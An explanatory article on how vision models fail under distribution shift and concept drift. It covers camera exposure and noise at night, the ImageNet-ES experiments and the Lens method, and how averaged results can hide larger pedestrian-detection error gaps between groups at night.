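# Testing Deployed Vision Models for Extreme Distribution Shift and Concept Drift, and Why Teams Often Skip It

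## What distribution shift and concept drift are

Distribution shift is any difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. For a vision model, the difference can come from nightfall, fog, a new camera or a different group of people. It can also come from a change in how people want the model to label things. Accuracy often falls as a result, sometimes sharply, and the usual test before release does not predict the drop. Engineers can test for such changes, but teams often skip that work.

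A vision model is a program that takes in an image and returns an answer about it. The image is a grid of numbers, with three for each pixel in an ordinary colour picture (the amounts of red, green and blue). A classifier returns one label for the whole picture, such as "benign" or "malignant" for a scan, while a detector returns labelled boxes around the objects in it. Most models also attach a number between 0 and 1 to each answer, which engineers call the model's confidence.

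Nobody writes the rule from image to answer by hand. Engineers collect images together with the right answers, known as ground truth, which people usually supply. Training is then a search over the adjustable numbers inside the program, often many millions of them. For each training image the computer compares the model's answer with the ground truth and works out a loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse, and it adjusts the program so that the average loss comes down:

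average loss = (1/n) × (loss on image 1 + loss on image 2 + … + loss on image n)

Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World*, point out that this recipe assumes that training and later images come from the same distribution. Training also reduces the average error across all training images, so if only one in a hundred shows a road at night, mistakes on night images may barely change that average.

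Engineers test whether a model can handle images outside its training set by holding some images back from training. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls this the holdout method and describes it as splitting the data into a training set and a test set, in the hope that the test set serves as a fresh sample. The split is usually random, which can leave the test set too similar to the training set. Suppose a team photographs one road junction with one camera through June, shuffles the 10,000 pictures and sets 2,000 aside for testing. The test pictures then show the same junction in the same June light as the training pictures, and some show the same car a second later. A high score on them is good evidence of how the model will do on more June pictures from that junction, but hardly any evidence of how it will do in December.

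This kind of test is an in-distribution test. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses images that differ in some known way from the training images. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) ran both tests on a century of American school portraits. They divided the timeline into periods, held back 30% of the pictures in each, and trained models on the remaining pictures up to a cutoff date. The held-back pictures from before the cutoff gave the in-distribution score, and all the pictures from after it gave the OOD score. They write that when data shifts over time, the standard held-out score "can look strong even as the model fails on future data".

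*Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) shows how far apart the two scores can be for AI that reads sensors in two mines, with nearly three years of data. The random split overstated performance in deployment by as much as 0.41, and the model that ranked best on the random split was not reliably the best underground. The second finding is arguably worse for a team that has to choose between models. Mine sensors are not cameras, so the 0.41 does not carry over to vision, but the advice drawn from it, to treat a random-split score as an upper bound, still applies.

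### Which part of the data changes

A little notation helps to separate the kinds of shift. Let X be the image and Y the right answer for it. The joint distribution P(X,Y) describes how often each pairing of image and answer turns up, and the rules of probability split it into two parts:

P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X)

P(X) describes how often each kind of image appears, such as dark images, blurred images or images of crowds. P(Y|X), read "the probability of Y given X", describes the right answer for a given image. Training is an attempt to estimate P(Y|X) from examples. Distribution shift means that P(X,Y) in deployment differs from P(X,Y) in the training data, and the types of shift differ in which part of P(X,Y) has changed.

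In covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs (or "covariates"), P(X), changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The images are darker, but a pedestrian should still be labeled a pedestrian. The paper also lists other causes, including a camera that starts to blur, more rain or fog than the designers planned for, and a car built for US roads but imported to the UK.

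A model's accuracy can fall even when the correct label for every input stays the same, because the model has learned only an estimate of P(Y|X). Piratla (2023) adds, in *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild*, that this estimate may rely on features that happened to accompany the label in the training data but do not elsewhere.

In concept drift, P(Y|X) changes, so the same image now has a different correct label. Say a factory accepts scratches of up to two millimetres in March and tightens the limit to one millimetre in April. The correct label for a photograph of a 1.5-millimetre scratch then changes from "pass" to "defect". Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, describe the medical version, which they call annotation shift. Two hospitals in one project may use slightly different grading scales, or senior radiologists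 may label the scans at one site and trainees at the other. Adding more images with the old labels cannot fix this, and someone may have to relabel the existing ones.

Experimenters can simulate both kinds of change by altering either the images or the labels. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) simulates covariate drift by blurring the images, adding noise or altering the colours, while keeping every label. For concept drift, it leaves the images unchanged and swaps the labels among the classes, as if every cat were now labelled a dog. To make the drift gradual, it gives each image its new label with a probability that changes over time.

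Label shift needs the joint distribution split the other way round, as P(Y) P(X|Y). Here P(Y), the share of each answer, changes, while P(X|Y), the look of each class, does not. Breast imaging supplies a stark case. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 36 of 78 test cases from Duke were malignant, against 27 of 103 at Emory and 447 of 449 in a third dataset, from iCAD. A program that answered "malignant" every time would have scored 46%, 26% and 99.6%. (The sites also differed in other ways, patients' ages among them, so this is not label shift in its pure form.)

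These types overlap more than their definitions suggest. For example, a faint smudge might appear on 10% of malignant scans and 5% of benign ones. If half of all patients have cancer, a scan with the smudge is malignant 67% of the time. If one patient in ten has cancer, that falls to 18%. The disease looks the same and is defined the same way in both places, but P(Y|X) differs because the disease is rarer in the second. This happens only with ambiguous images. When the label is deterministic, label shift and covariate shift can hold at once, according to the textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*. More generally, Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022), in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation*, show that if any one of P(X), P(Y), P(Y|X) and P(X|Y) changes, at least one of the others must change too.

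The terminology is inconsistent, and Bayram and colleagues needed whole tables to list the competing names. The review *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) applies "concept drift" to any change in P(X,Y), which *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) describes as common usage among people who work on data streams. When a new class of object appears, *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) calls it concept shift, while Hodge and colleagues call it label shift. The narrow sense of concept drift, a change in P(Y|X), is more useful in practice because it separates problems that need different remedies. Correctly labeled night images can help with nightfall, but under the factory's new scratch limit, the old labels themselves are wrong. The distinction also matters for detection, because a check of the images alone cannot detect a change that leaves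 them unaltered.

### When a shift is extreme

A shift is extreme when the new images are rare in the training data or absent from it. Whether a shift is extreme therefore depends on the particular training set as well as the new images. Heavy snow is extreme for a detector trained only on pictures from Phoenix, but ordinary for one trained on pictures from Tromsø. More generally, Piratla writes that as training data covers more settings, the distance from a new setting to the nearest familiar one shrinks, and performance in the new setting improves. Castro and colleagues note that there are no guarantees for kinds of variation that are missing from the training data.

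Extreme conditions often fall within a system's operating conditions, meaning the range of light, weather, places, cameras and people in which its makers intend it to work. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector for the European market. The model may fail to learn a rare European sign that appears in only a handful of training images, even though the sign is within the detector's operating conditions. This is more worrying than a failure to read a Chinese sign, which is outside those conditions, because the system's safety claims cover the European sign but not the Chinese one.

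Very large training sets extend this boundary but do not remove it. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks, are trained on enormous datasets. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, reports that they still occasionally make unacceptable errors under distribution shift.

### A worked example: the same detector in winter

A shift can substantially reduce a model's accuracy without being extreme. A hypothetical detector is right on 96% of day images and 76% of night images. Night images make up 5% of the team's test set, so its accuracy there is 95%. In winter, half of the images it receives are night images, and its accuracy falls to 86%.

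| 1,000 images from | Day images (right) | Night images (right) | Right in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test set | 950 (912) | 50 (38) | 950, or 95.0% |
| Winter use | 500 (480) | 500 (380) | 860, or 86.0% |

Errors have risen from 50 to 140 per thousand, although the detector and the labelling rule are the same. Only P(X) has changed, so this is a covariate shift. It is rather hard to notice, because the winter images need not look out of place in the test set. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, call this kind of change in the mix of images a subgroup shift. They contrast it with a shift to images of worse quality than any in the original data.

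The 95.0% was a correct weighted average, but the weights came from how the team happened to collect its pictures. With separate day and night scores, which the 95.0% alone doesn't provide, anyone can calculate the accuracy for any mix as 96 minus 20 times the share of night images, in percentage points. This forecast still assumes that winter nights resemble the 50 night images in the test set. If winter nights bring snow and the test nights did not, the 76% night score is in doubt as well.

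### Accuracy, calibration, reliability and fairness

Everything so far has been about accuracy, the share of answers that are right. An accurate model can still do badly on other things people need from it.

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives an answer with confidence 0.9, it is right about nine times in ten. If the detector above attached a confidence of 0.95 to every answer, it would look perfectly calibrated on the test set but be overconfident by nine percentage points in winter. If it instead reported 0.96 by day and 0.76 by night, it would make just as many mistakes, but its confidence would match its accuracy in any season, and a driver-assistance system could slow the car when confidence was low.

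Reliability means that performance holds up across the operating conditions and over time. Adhikarla and colleagues treat the related idea of robustness as only consistency between training and test results, so a model that does badly on both still counts as robust. Consistency alone is a poor goal, because a detector that was right 76% of the time by day and by night would be steadier than the one in the example but no better in either condition.

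Fairness here concerns how a model's errors are distributed across groups of people. The subgroup gap is the difference in error rate between two groups under the same conditions. Koch and colleagues trained a model to grade diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, and it graded 87% of the test images correctly. Its sensitivity, the share of patients needing referral whom it caught, ranged from 0.79 for one ethnic group to 0.50 for Native American patients, though the lower figure is a rough estimate based on only 261 test images. The model's accuracy in deciding whether to refer those same patients was still 0.88. Most of their images showed no disease that required referral, so missing half of those that did lowered accuracy only slightly.

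### Testing before release and monitoring after it

If a model is tested before release, the team can still delay the product or narrow its operating conditions. Testers choose the test conditions, gather images with ground truth and score the model on them. For systems that could hurt people, Hodge and colleagues want independent testers to do this, using some samples chosen to find the model's limits.

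Monitoring means checking a model's inputs, outputs or results while it is in use. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, define it broadly as any kind of measurement once a system is at least partly in operation. They write mainly about generative AI but consider the concepts relevant to other machine learning. They argue for monitoring because evaluations before release mostly take place in controlled settings, which cannot account for what happens in real use. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) presents a similar view, that testing beforehand catches certain kinds of failure but cannot fully anticipate the rest.

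Testing before release and monitoring after it cannot replace each other. A separate night score before release would have let the team forecast the 86.0%, whereas monitoring finds the winter problem only after errors have begun to reach people. But a test in March cannot include a scratch limit that the factory will not adopt until April. Monitoring is also difficult because ground truth after release is often late, expensive or unavailable, a problem that *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) stresses for medicine. The team with the winter detector could learn from the images alone, within days, that half of them were dark, but it could not measure the 86.0% until somebody had labelled a sample.

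## How a change in lighting leads to a wrong prediction

The winter detector's extra errors at night can start at several steps between the street lamp lighting the scene and the detector predicting a label. Some steps permanently destroy information about the scene. Others only change the numbers that represent it, and a network may cope with that if its training images included similar changes. The example in this section is a pedestrian in a dark coat crossing a grey road at night in front of a car with a camera.

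### Light, exposure and noise

Light from the lamp bounces off the coat and the road, and a little of it passes through the lens to the sensor, a grid of light-sensitive cells. Each cell in effect counts photons, the smallest units of light, while the shutter is open. The picture's brightness also depends on three camera settings, and Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) describe the drawbacks of each in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*. A wider aperture (the lens opening) admits more light but keeps less of the scene in focus. A slower shutter collects light for longer but blurs anything that moves, such as the pedestrian. A higher ISO amplifies the signal but collects no more light, and it can add noise.

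Photons arrive at random, so if a cell collects λ photons on average, its count has a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of √λ. Suppose that by day a cell aimed at the coat collects 10,000 photons on average and a cell aimed at the road collects 11,000. At night these averages fall to 100 and 110.

| | Coat | Road | Difference | Typical noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 10,000 | 11,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
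| Night | 100 | 110 | 10 | 10 |
| Night, brightened 100 times in software | 10,000 | 11,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

By day the coat stands out clearly from the road. At night the difference in brightness between them is no bigger than the noise, and brightening the image multiplies the difference and the noise by the same amount. The brightened image has the right average brightness, but it's ten times as noisy as the daytime one.

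Software can recover some of the lost contrast by averaging neighbouring cells. The average over a block of 100 cells varies by only about 1 photon, so the difference of 10 is visible again, but the picture is ten times coarser in each direction. A nearby pedestrian may still be visible, but a distant one who covers only a few cells will not. Dark surfaces such as asphalt, a black coat or dark skin reach this limit first.

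The camera's electronics add more noise. *DarkQA* (Park, Ha and colleagues, 2025), a test of how well AI models answer questions about dark rooms, simulates three kinds: random errors when the circuits read out each cell, faint bands where every cell in a row is off by the same amount, and rounding when the signal is converted to a whole number. These errors are small compared with the signal in daylight, but they may not be at night.

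Too much light destroys information in a different way. Each cell can record only up to a maximum, say 50,000 photons. If an oncoming headlight sends 60,000 to one cell and 80,000 to its neighbour, both record 50,000 and the difference between them is lost. Darkening the picture afterwards turns the white patch grey but doesn't restore that difference.

According to *SLCFormer* (2025), a paper on removing lens flare, glare also spreads because strong light scatters off lens surfaces, coatings and the iris, and the effect is most prominent at night, when lamps contrast sharply with a dark background. Suppose the scattered light adds 5,000 photons to the cells that show the coat and the road. The difference between them is still 10 photons. Software could subtract the extra brightness but not the noise, which has risen from 10 to about 71. Where flare completely covers the scene, *LUCID* (2026)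 uses generative models to infer the missing content. That may be fine for a holiday photograph, but it can't show whether a road is empty, because the hidden part of the image is invented.

### The camera's automatic processing

The camera then turns the counts into an image file. Most cells sit behind a red, green or blue filter, so the processor fills in the two missing colours from neighbouring cells. It also corrects the colours for the tint of the light, applies a curve that lifts dark tones, and rounds each value to one of 256 levels. Many cameras smooth away noise as well. The colour corrections and the curve are mostly reversible, because they only rescale the numbers, but smoothing and rounding can permanently erase fine texture.

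The simulation in *DarkQA* shows how much rounding alone can remove. Photographers measure light in stops, and losing one stop halves it. In the version of the test without noise, a loss of E stops changes each pixel as follows:

new value = old value × 2^(−E/2.2)

The darkest level in the test is nine stops down, or 1/512 of the original light. A pure white pixel falls from 255 to 15, which leaves 16 levels for the whole picture instead of 256. Two greys with values of 100 and 105 both become 6. Multiplying by 17 brings both back to 102, and software can't recover the original difference from those two values. Working from the sensor's raw data would avoid some of this rounding, but not the shortage of photons. Baek and colleagues write that the results of any later processing are "fundamentally bounded" by the sensor's original electrical signal.

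Brightening an image can still help a network, even though it adds no information about the scene, because it moves the pixel values closer to those in the training images. Park and colleagues tested this with an enhancement program called DarkIR. Accuracy improved at the two darkest levels but fell at the three milder ones, presumably because the models already worked adequately there and the program's distortions did more harm than good. Even where accuracy improved, it remained lower than on well-lit images.

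### From pixels to features and confidence

The early layers of a vision network calculate weighted sums over small patches of pixels. A simple edge detector subtracts one pixel from its neighbour. If a coat pixel has a value of 60 and the road pixel next to it has a value of 90, the result is 30. At half the brightness, the result is 15, which is weaker but still usable. Many networks also rescale their inputs or intermediate values in ways that partly cancel such a change. If both pixels are saturated at 255, the result is 0 and the edge is lost. Noise produces edges where the scene has none.

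Later layers combine these results into features, which are numbers that respond to larger patterns such as a leg or a wheel. The last layer gives each class a score, and a formula called softmax converts the scores into shares that add up to 1:

share of class c = e^(score of c) ÷ (sum of e^(score) over all classes)

The class with the largest share becomes the label, and the share itself is the confidence. Suppose the daytime image gets scores of 5 for "pedestrian", 3 for "post" and 1 for "empty road". The network predicts "pedestrian" with a confidence of 0.87. At night the leg-like features weaken, and the scores become 2.0, 2.4 and 1.5. The prediction is now "post", with a confidence of 0.48. The drop in confidence is a useful warning, but the formula does not guarantee that a wrong prediction will have low confidence. The shares must add up to 1 whatever the image contains, and noise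 that resembles a post can produce a confident mistake.

### Brightness and background as learned shortcuts

A network can also fail on a clear image because it learned to use the light itself as evidence. Suppose a training set has 1,000 owls, 900 of them photographed at night, and 1,000 pigeons, 950 of them photographed by day. A rule that labels dark images "owl" and bright images "pigeon" is right 92.5% of the time. Training favors this rule because it lowers the average loss, and average brightness is much easier to compute than the shape of a beak. A random test split contains the same pattern, so the shortcut also scores well on the in-distribution test. At a falconry display at noon, the rule would label every owl a pigeon.

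A model can learn to use the background as a shortcut in the same way, and that shortcut can fail when the lighting changes. A boat classifier that relies on blue water may do badly at dusk, when the water looks black, even if the boat is still easy to see.

The argument that large networks rely on brightness in this way is stronger than the direct evidence for it. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) found related evidence in CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with captions, and in similar networks. The networks' features group pictures partly by camera model and file compression, not only by content. So these networks store information about how a picture was taken, which is a precondition for using light as a cue.

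*DarkQA* reports similar errors. At the darkest level, the open model LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B answered "black" to 87.7% of questions about an object's colour, although only 15.0% of the objects were black. It also called 67.0% of rooms living rooms, when only 32.4% were, which looks more like falling back on a common answer. When asked whether an object was present, it missed 89% of those that were there, the more dangerous error for a car, and wrongly reported only 5% of those that were not.

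### ImageNet-ES: the same pictures under different exposures

Photographs taken by day and by night differ in much more than light, so comparing them cannot show the effect of light alone. To isolate that effect, Baek and colleagues in 2024 displayed 2,000 images from Tiny ImageNet, a collection with 200 classes, on a large screen in a blacked-out room. They photographed each image with the ceiling lamps on and off, and varied the camera's aperture, shutter speed and ISO. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, contains 202,000 photographs.

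The test half covers 1,000 of the images, each photographed at 27 manual settings and with 5 automatic exposures under both kinds of lighting. The brightest manual combination of aperture and shutter speed lets in about 2,560 times as much light as the darkest. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models. The "best setting" is the manual setting that turned out to give the highest accuracy, so it shows what was possible, not what a camera would have chosen.

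| Model (size in parameters) | Original images | Automatic exposure | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (26 million) | 86.3 | 32.2 | 80.1 |
| EfficientNet-B0 (5 million) | 88.1 | 51.4 | 83.8 |
| SwinV2-B (88 million) | 92.0 | 60.1 | 89.0 |
| OpenCLIP-h (632 million) | 94.7 | 79.1 | 94.7 |
| DINOv2-g (1.1 billion) | 94.7 | 84.3 | 94.2 |

The camera's exposure causes the loss in accuracy. Photographing a screen does little harm in itself, since the largest models lost almost nothing at the best setting. Turning the room lights on or off changed accuracy under automatic exposure by only 2.4 to 4.4 points in the four models compared, far less than the gap between automatic exposure and the best setting. Camera makers design automatic exposure to produce photographs that people like, which are not always photographs that a network can classify. Some of the photographs that the models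 classified best were so pale that a person would struggle to make out the subject.

The screen is also the weak point of the experiment because it emits light, like a traffic signal, whereas a pedestrian only reflects it.

### ImageNet-ES Diverse and the Lens method

Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, therefore repeated the experiment with prints. They printed 1,000 of the images on A4 sheets and photographed them under six settings of two lamps, which varied in strength and direction. With 27 manual and 5 automatic exposures of each print under each light, the new dataset, ImageNet-ES Diverse, contains 192,000 photographs. (They left out the setting with both lamps off, because the prints came out black.)

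The same paper introduced Lens, a method that changes the photograph and leaves the network alone. The camera takes several pictures of the scene at different settings, the network classifies each one, and Lens keeps the picture on which the network is most confident. It needs no labels and no further training. These are the results on the prints, again in percent:

| Model | Automatic exposure | Random setting | Lens | Best setting for each picture |
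|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 17.6 | 12.0 | 43.3 | 63.1 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 21.8 | 14.0 | 45.9 | 66.9 |
| SwinV2-B | 30.8 | 18.5 | 55.3 | 74.6 |
| OpenCLIP-h | 45.5 | 29.3 | 74.4 | 87.9 |
| DINOv2-g | 62.8 | 35.3 | 82.9 | 92.8 |
| Average of all 12 models | 34.2 | 21.4 | 59.8 | 77.3 |

The models were much less accurate on prints seen by reflected light than on images shown on a screen. Under automatic exposure, ResNet-50 classified fewer than one print in five correctly. The last column somewhat overstates accuracy because it counts a picture as correct if any of 27 attempts succeeded, and some of those successes will be luck.

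Baek and colleagues report that Lens improves accuracy by up to 47.58 percentage points. They do not say which comparison produced this figure, but the only gap in their results that fits is for DINOv2-g on the prints, which scored 82.9% with Lens and 35.3% with a random setting. The random baseline averages over all 27 manual settings, including some that give nearly black or nearly white pictures, and no real camera chooses its exposure that way. Against automatic exposure, the same model gained 20.1 points on the same prints. The largest gain over automatic exposure was 46.5 points, for ResNet-50 on the screen photographs. The average gain was about 26 points on both datasets, which is still a big improvement for a method that does not change the network.

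Speed is a more serious limitation. Taking all 27 pictures takes 2.41 seconds, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels 33 metres. Baek and colleagues cut this to 0.16 seconds by using only the 18 settings that were quickest to capture. With this change, the accuracy of ResNet-18, a small network, fell only from 73.8% to 73.7% on the screen photographs. On the prints it fell from 34.6% to 25.1%, probably because fast shutters collect too little reflected light. Lens therefore seems better suited to a fixed inspection camera than to a moving car.

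No single setting would work instead. When Baek and colleagues used the setting with the best average accuracy across all the models and both datasets, ResNet-50 scored only 49.5% on the screen photographs. It had scored 80.1% in the earlier experiment, with a setting chosen for those photographs.

*Measurement Plasticity* (Im, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used both datasets to compare taking a better photograph with processing a bad one better. CLIP scored 87.6% on the original images, but 49.0% on ImageNet-ES and 37.7% on Diverse under automatic exposure. Methods that adapt the model or its predictions after the photograph is taken reached at most 58.2% and 41.7%. Adding copies of the photograph with artificially altered brightness, hue and saturation did not help, and on ImageNet-ES it lowered the score of every method tested with it. The paper's own method, which takes several real exposures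 and combines their predictions by vote, reached 87.9% and 67.3%.

### Why unusual images and wrong answers are different things

A warning system is meant to detect when a model is likely to be wrong. Many designs use an out-of-distribution (OOD) score, which measures how far an image lies from the training data. Baek and colleagues compared four recent OOD methods with the model's own confidence under changes in light. They found that the OOD scores of right and wrong predictions largely overlapped, while confidence separated them better. When the researchers used the OOD scores to choose the exposure in Lens, ResNet-18 scored between 47.2% and 53.4% on ImageNet-ES, compared with 73.8% when they used confidence.

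The 2024 experiments suggest a reason. Researchers developed the newer OOD methods to detect new kinds of object, such as a texture that belongs to none of the classes, and ViM was the best of five methods at that. On the badly exposed photographs, it was among the worst. As accuracy approached zero, ViM rated the images as more similar to the training data. An alarm based on ViM could therefore fail to go off when bad exposure causes wrong predictions. It could also go off unnecessarily, because a model can correctly label a picture that looks nothing like the training data.

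Confidence alone is not a reliable warning either. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that Lens can pick an exposure on which a badly calibrated model is confidently wrong. Among the pictures that Lens chose from Diverse, Im and colleagues found that many of those the model got wrong had features unusually far from those of ordinary ImageNet images. Measuring that distance helped only in the network's early layers, which respond to edges and textures. Their method scored 67.3% on Diverse with the first three layers and 18.2% with all twelve. A warning system for bad light might therefore combine confidence with a check on the early layers. Whichever signal a team uses, it should test the system on real dark and overexposed photographs and count the errors it misses, because detecting unfamiliar objects well does not mean that a system will detect errors caused by bad light.

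### Vision-language models in poor light

The networks in these tables choose from a fixed list of classes. A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in words, and it has usually been trained on far more data. Results for these models in poor light look contradictory at first.

In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) strongly darkened pictures in software and found that nine open models lost only 1.6 points on average on a test of general visual questions. The models lost 8.1 points when the pictures were mildly blurred, as if seen through frosted glass. In industrial inspection, *RobustMAD* (2026) reports that small models lost 0.8 to 2.4 points on low-quality images, such as blurred or poorly lit ones. *DarkQA* found much larger losses. At its two darkest levels, some models scored between 30% and 35%, where random guessing would give 33%, and at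 the darkest level some did worse than a text-only model.

Much of the disagreement is probably because some darkening methods destroy more information than others. Software darkening mostly rescales pixel values, which large models seem to handle well. *DarkQA* reduces the light to as little as 1/512 of the original and adds sensor noise, and the models' performance dropped more with the noise than without it.

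People don't necessarily do better with the same pictures. Park and colleagues also tested GPT-4o and people on open-ended questions about indoor scenes. At 1/181 of the light, GPT-4o's score fell from 75.0% to 66.8%, while people's fell from 85.1% to 50.7%. A model reads pixel values directly and can pick up differences too faint to see on a display. It may also guess well from the question alone, and this comparison does not separate these two explanations.

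Newer models have not solved the problem. *RoboStressBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on difficult scenes of the kind a robot might meet. On wholly underexposed scenes, GPT-5.5 scored 41.8% and Gemini-3.1 scored 44.3%. With glare or highlights in part of the picture, they scored 65.9% and 54.1%. Each condition has its own pictures and questions, so these scores don't show how much the lighting lowered accuracy. The 64-token limit on answers may also have lowered the scores of models that normally reason at length. In the study's before-and-after comparison, the Qwen3.6 models fell from 64.3% to 40.1%, but that comparison mixes lighting with clutter, odd viewpoints and reflective materials. OpenAI and Google have both released stronger models since.

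Changing the sensor may help in cases that a better model cannot fix. *Learning to See through Illumination Extremes with Event Streaming* (2026) proposes giving the model data from an event camera, whose pixels record changes in brightness rather than absolute brightness. Event cameras still work in low light and in overexposed scenes where ordinary cameras fail.

A vision-language model could in principle also serve as its own warning system, if it could detect when the camera has failed to capture something. *ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on real driving scenes, mostly in bad weather and some at night, by asking models whether an object was fully, partly or not at all observable to the camera. GPT-5 was right 48.8% of the time and Gemini-3.1-Pro 63.8%, although Gemini-3.1-Pro had helped draft the reference answers, which people then checked. When asked what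 the car should do, both models nearly always chose the cautious action (92% and almost 100%). But they identified the source of danger only 53% and 68% of the time, so a car that relied on them would often slow down without having located it.

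## How shifts change which people bear the errors

A test can find almost no overall difference in error rates between two groups of people even when a model makes many more mistakes on one of them at night. The overall gap is an average over conditions, like the winter detector's 95.0%, so a large gap in a rare condition may barely affect it.

Each group's overall miss rate is weighted by the share of its images that come from each condition. If both groups meet the same mix of conditions, subtracting one overall rate from the other gives:

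overall subgroup gap = sum over all conditions of (share of images) × (gap in that condition)

Suppose a detector misses one group 10 percentage points more often than another, but only in night rain, which makes up 2% of the test images. That adds just 0.2 points to the overall gap, which most engineers would take for noise. If night rain makes up 20% of images during a wet winter, the same detector has an overall gap of 2 points.

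### Pedestrian detectors by day and at night

Researchers have studied this question most directly in pedestrian detection. An early paper, *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019), found that several leading detection models did uniformly worse on pedestrians with Fitzpatrick skin types 4 to 6, the darker half of a six-point dermatological scale.

In their 2023 preprint, *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, Li, Sarro and colleagues tested eight detectors on 8,311 street images. They counted a pedestrian as missed if no predicted box overlapped the true one by more than half. They reported that the detectors missed dark-skinned people 7.5 percentage points more often than light-skinned people, and that this gap grew at night. The final version, retitled *Bias Behind the Wheel*, lists the same eight detectors and the same 3,513 skin-tone labels but reports almost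 no gap, with light-skinned people missed slightly more often. The table gives the final version's miss rates in percent, averaged over the detectors, with the gap in percentage points in brackets.

| Groups compared | Day | Night | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light-skinned / dark-skinned | 27.3 / 27.2 (0.15) | 47.2 / 44.0 (3.16) | 30.2 / 29.7 (0.44) |
| Women / men | 17.3 / 17.2 (0.09) | 36.6 / 33.2 (3.37) | 21.5 / 20.3 (1.19) |
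| Children / adults | 41.3 / 18.8 (22.45) | 63.2 / 37.7 (25.48) | 43.9 / 23.8 (20.14) |

With the skin-tone figures, the formula gives an overall gap of about 0.45 points if 10% of images come from the night, and 1.66 points if half of them do. Neither the day gap nor the night gap was statistically significant on average, so the numbers illustrate the arithmetic better than they show that light-skinned people are in more danger. They certainly don't support the preprint's title. (The eight daytime differences actually average −0.04, not 0.15. With that figure, and the 15% share of night images that the published percentages imply, the formula gives exactly the 0.44 in the last column.)

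Averaging concealed a real difference in how often the detectors missed women and men. At night, six of the eight missed women significantly more often, but the overall gap of 1.19 points was not significant.

In the row for children, the overall gap is smaller than both the day gap and the night gap because the two groups did not appear in the same mix of conditions. The published percentages imply that about 26% of the adults, but only 12% of the children, appeared in night images, so the adults' overall score includes more of the hard cases. If children had appeared at night as often as adults, the overall gap would have been about 23.2 points. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) recommends this kind of weighted comparison when groups differ in their data. Even a team that considers fairness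 irrelevant to its product would presumably want to know that its detector misses 63% of children at night.

Size probably explains much of the gap for children. Li and colleagues found that the boxes around children, and the boxes the detectors missed, were all at most 400 pixels high and 200 wide. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) therefore treats a pedestrian's height in the image as a separate variable. The gap stayed about the same when Li and colleagues randomly removed up to 80% of the adults from the test set, so the unequal numbers there did not cause it, but a shortage of children in the training data still could have.

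Not every shift changes the gap between adults and children. In rain, the detectors' average miss rate rose from 17.9% to 29.1% for adults and from 39.2% to 50.6% for children, an increase of about 11 percentage points for each group. This result is rough because it comes from only 277 rainy images.

A small gap between groups can also mean that a detector performs badly for everyone. At night, CSP, one of the eight detectors, missed 92.2% of light-skinned and 92.4% of dark-skinned pedestrians. If a fairness report gave only the 0.2-point gap and left out the miss rates, readers could mistake CSP for a good detector.

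### Skin tone and ambient darkness

Dark skin should be harder to detect at night for the same reason the pedestrian's dark coat is. In *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024) tried to separate the effect of skin tone from that of a dark scene. They used DETR, a detector that can use the whole image at once, and FACET, a set of 32,000 photographs in which annotators had rated people's skin on the ten-point Monk scale. They also placed simulated pedestrians in a virtual town.

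| Comparison | Whom DETR detected better |
|---|---|
| Photographs darkened in software | Lighter-skinned people, at every level of darkness |
| The same, with 1,000 random images per skin tone | Lighter-skinned people in general, but with no clear difference in confidence |
| Photographs labelled "well-lit" | Lighter-skinned people |
| Photographs labelled "dimly-lit" | Little difference |
| Darkened photographs, without those that mix skin tones | Darker-skinned people |
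| Simulated street in fog | Little difference |

These results are hard to explain simply by darkness hiding dark skin. The software darkened images by multiplying every pixel by the same factor, which leaves out the photon noise that matters most in a real night scene. The gap was smaller in real poor light than in good light. The reversal in the fifth row came only from choosing different photographs. Pathiraja and colleagues suggest that the detector spreads its predicted boxes and its confidence unevenly when people with different skin tones share a picture. Another possibility is that photographs with only one skin tone contain fewer people, and so are easier in ways that vary between groups.

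The simulation controlled the scene much better, since each run filled the town with one type of pedestrian and one level of fog. But it had only one pedestrian model for each skin tone, and clothes covered everything except the face and hands. A detector that relies on whole-body shape may hardly use skin tone. By contrast, *WIDER-FAIR* (2026), a set of demographic labels for testing face detectors, notes that earlier studies agree that face detectors do worse on dark-skinned people, though they disagree about whether men or women are harder to detect.

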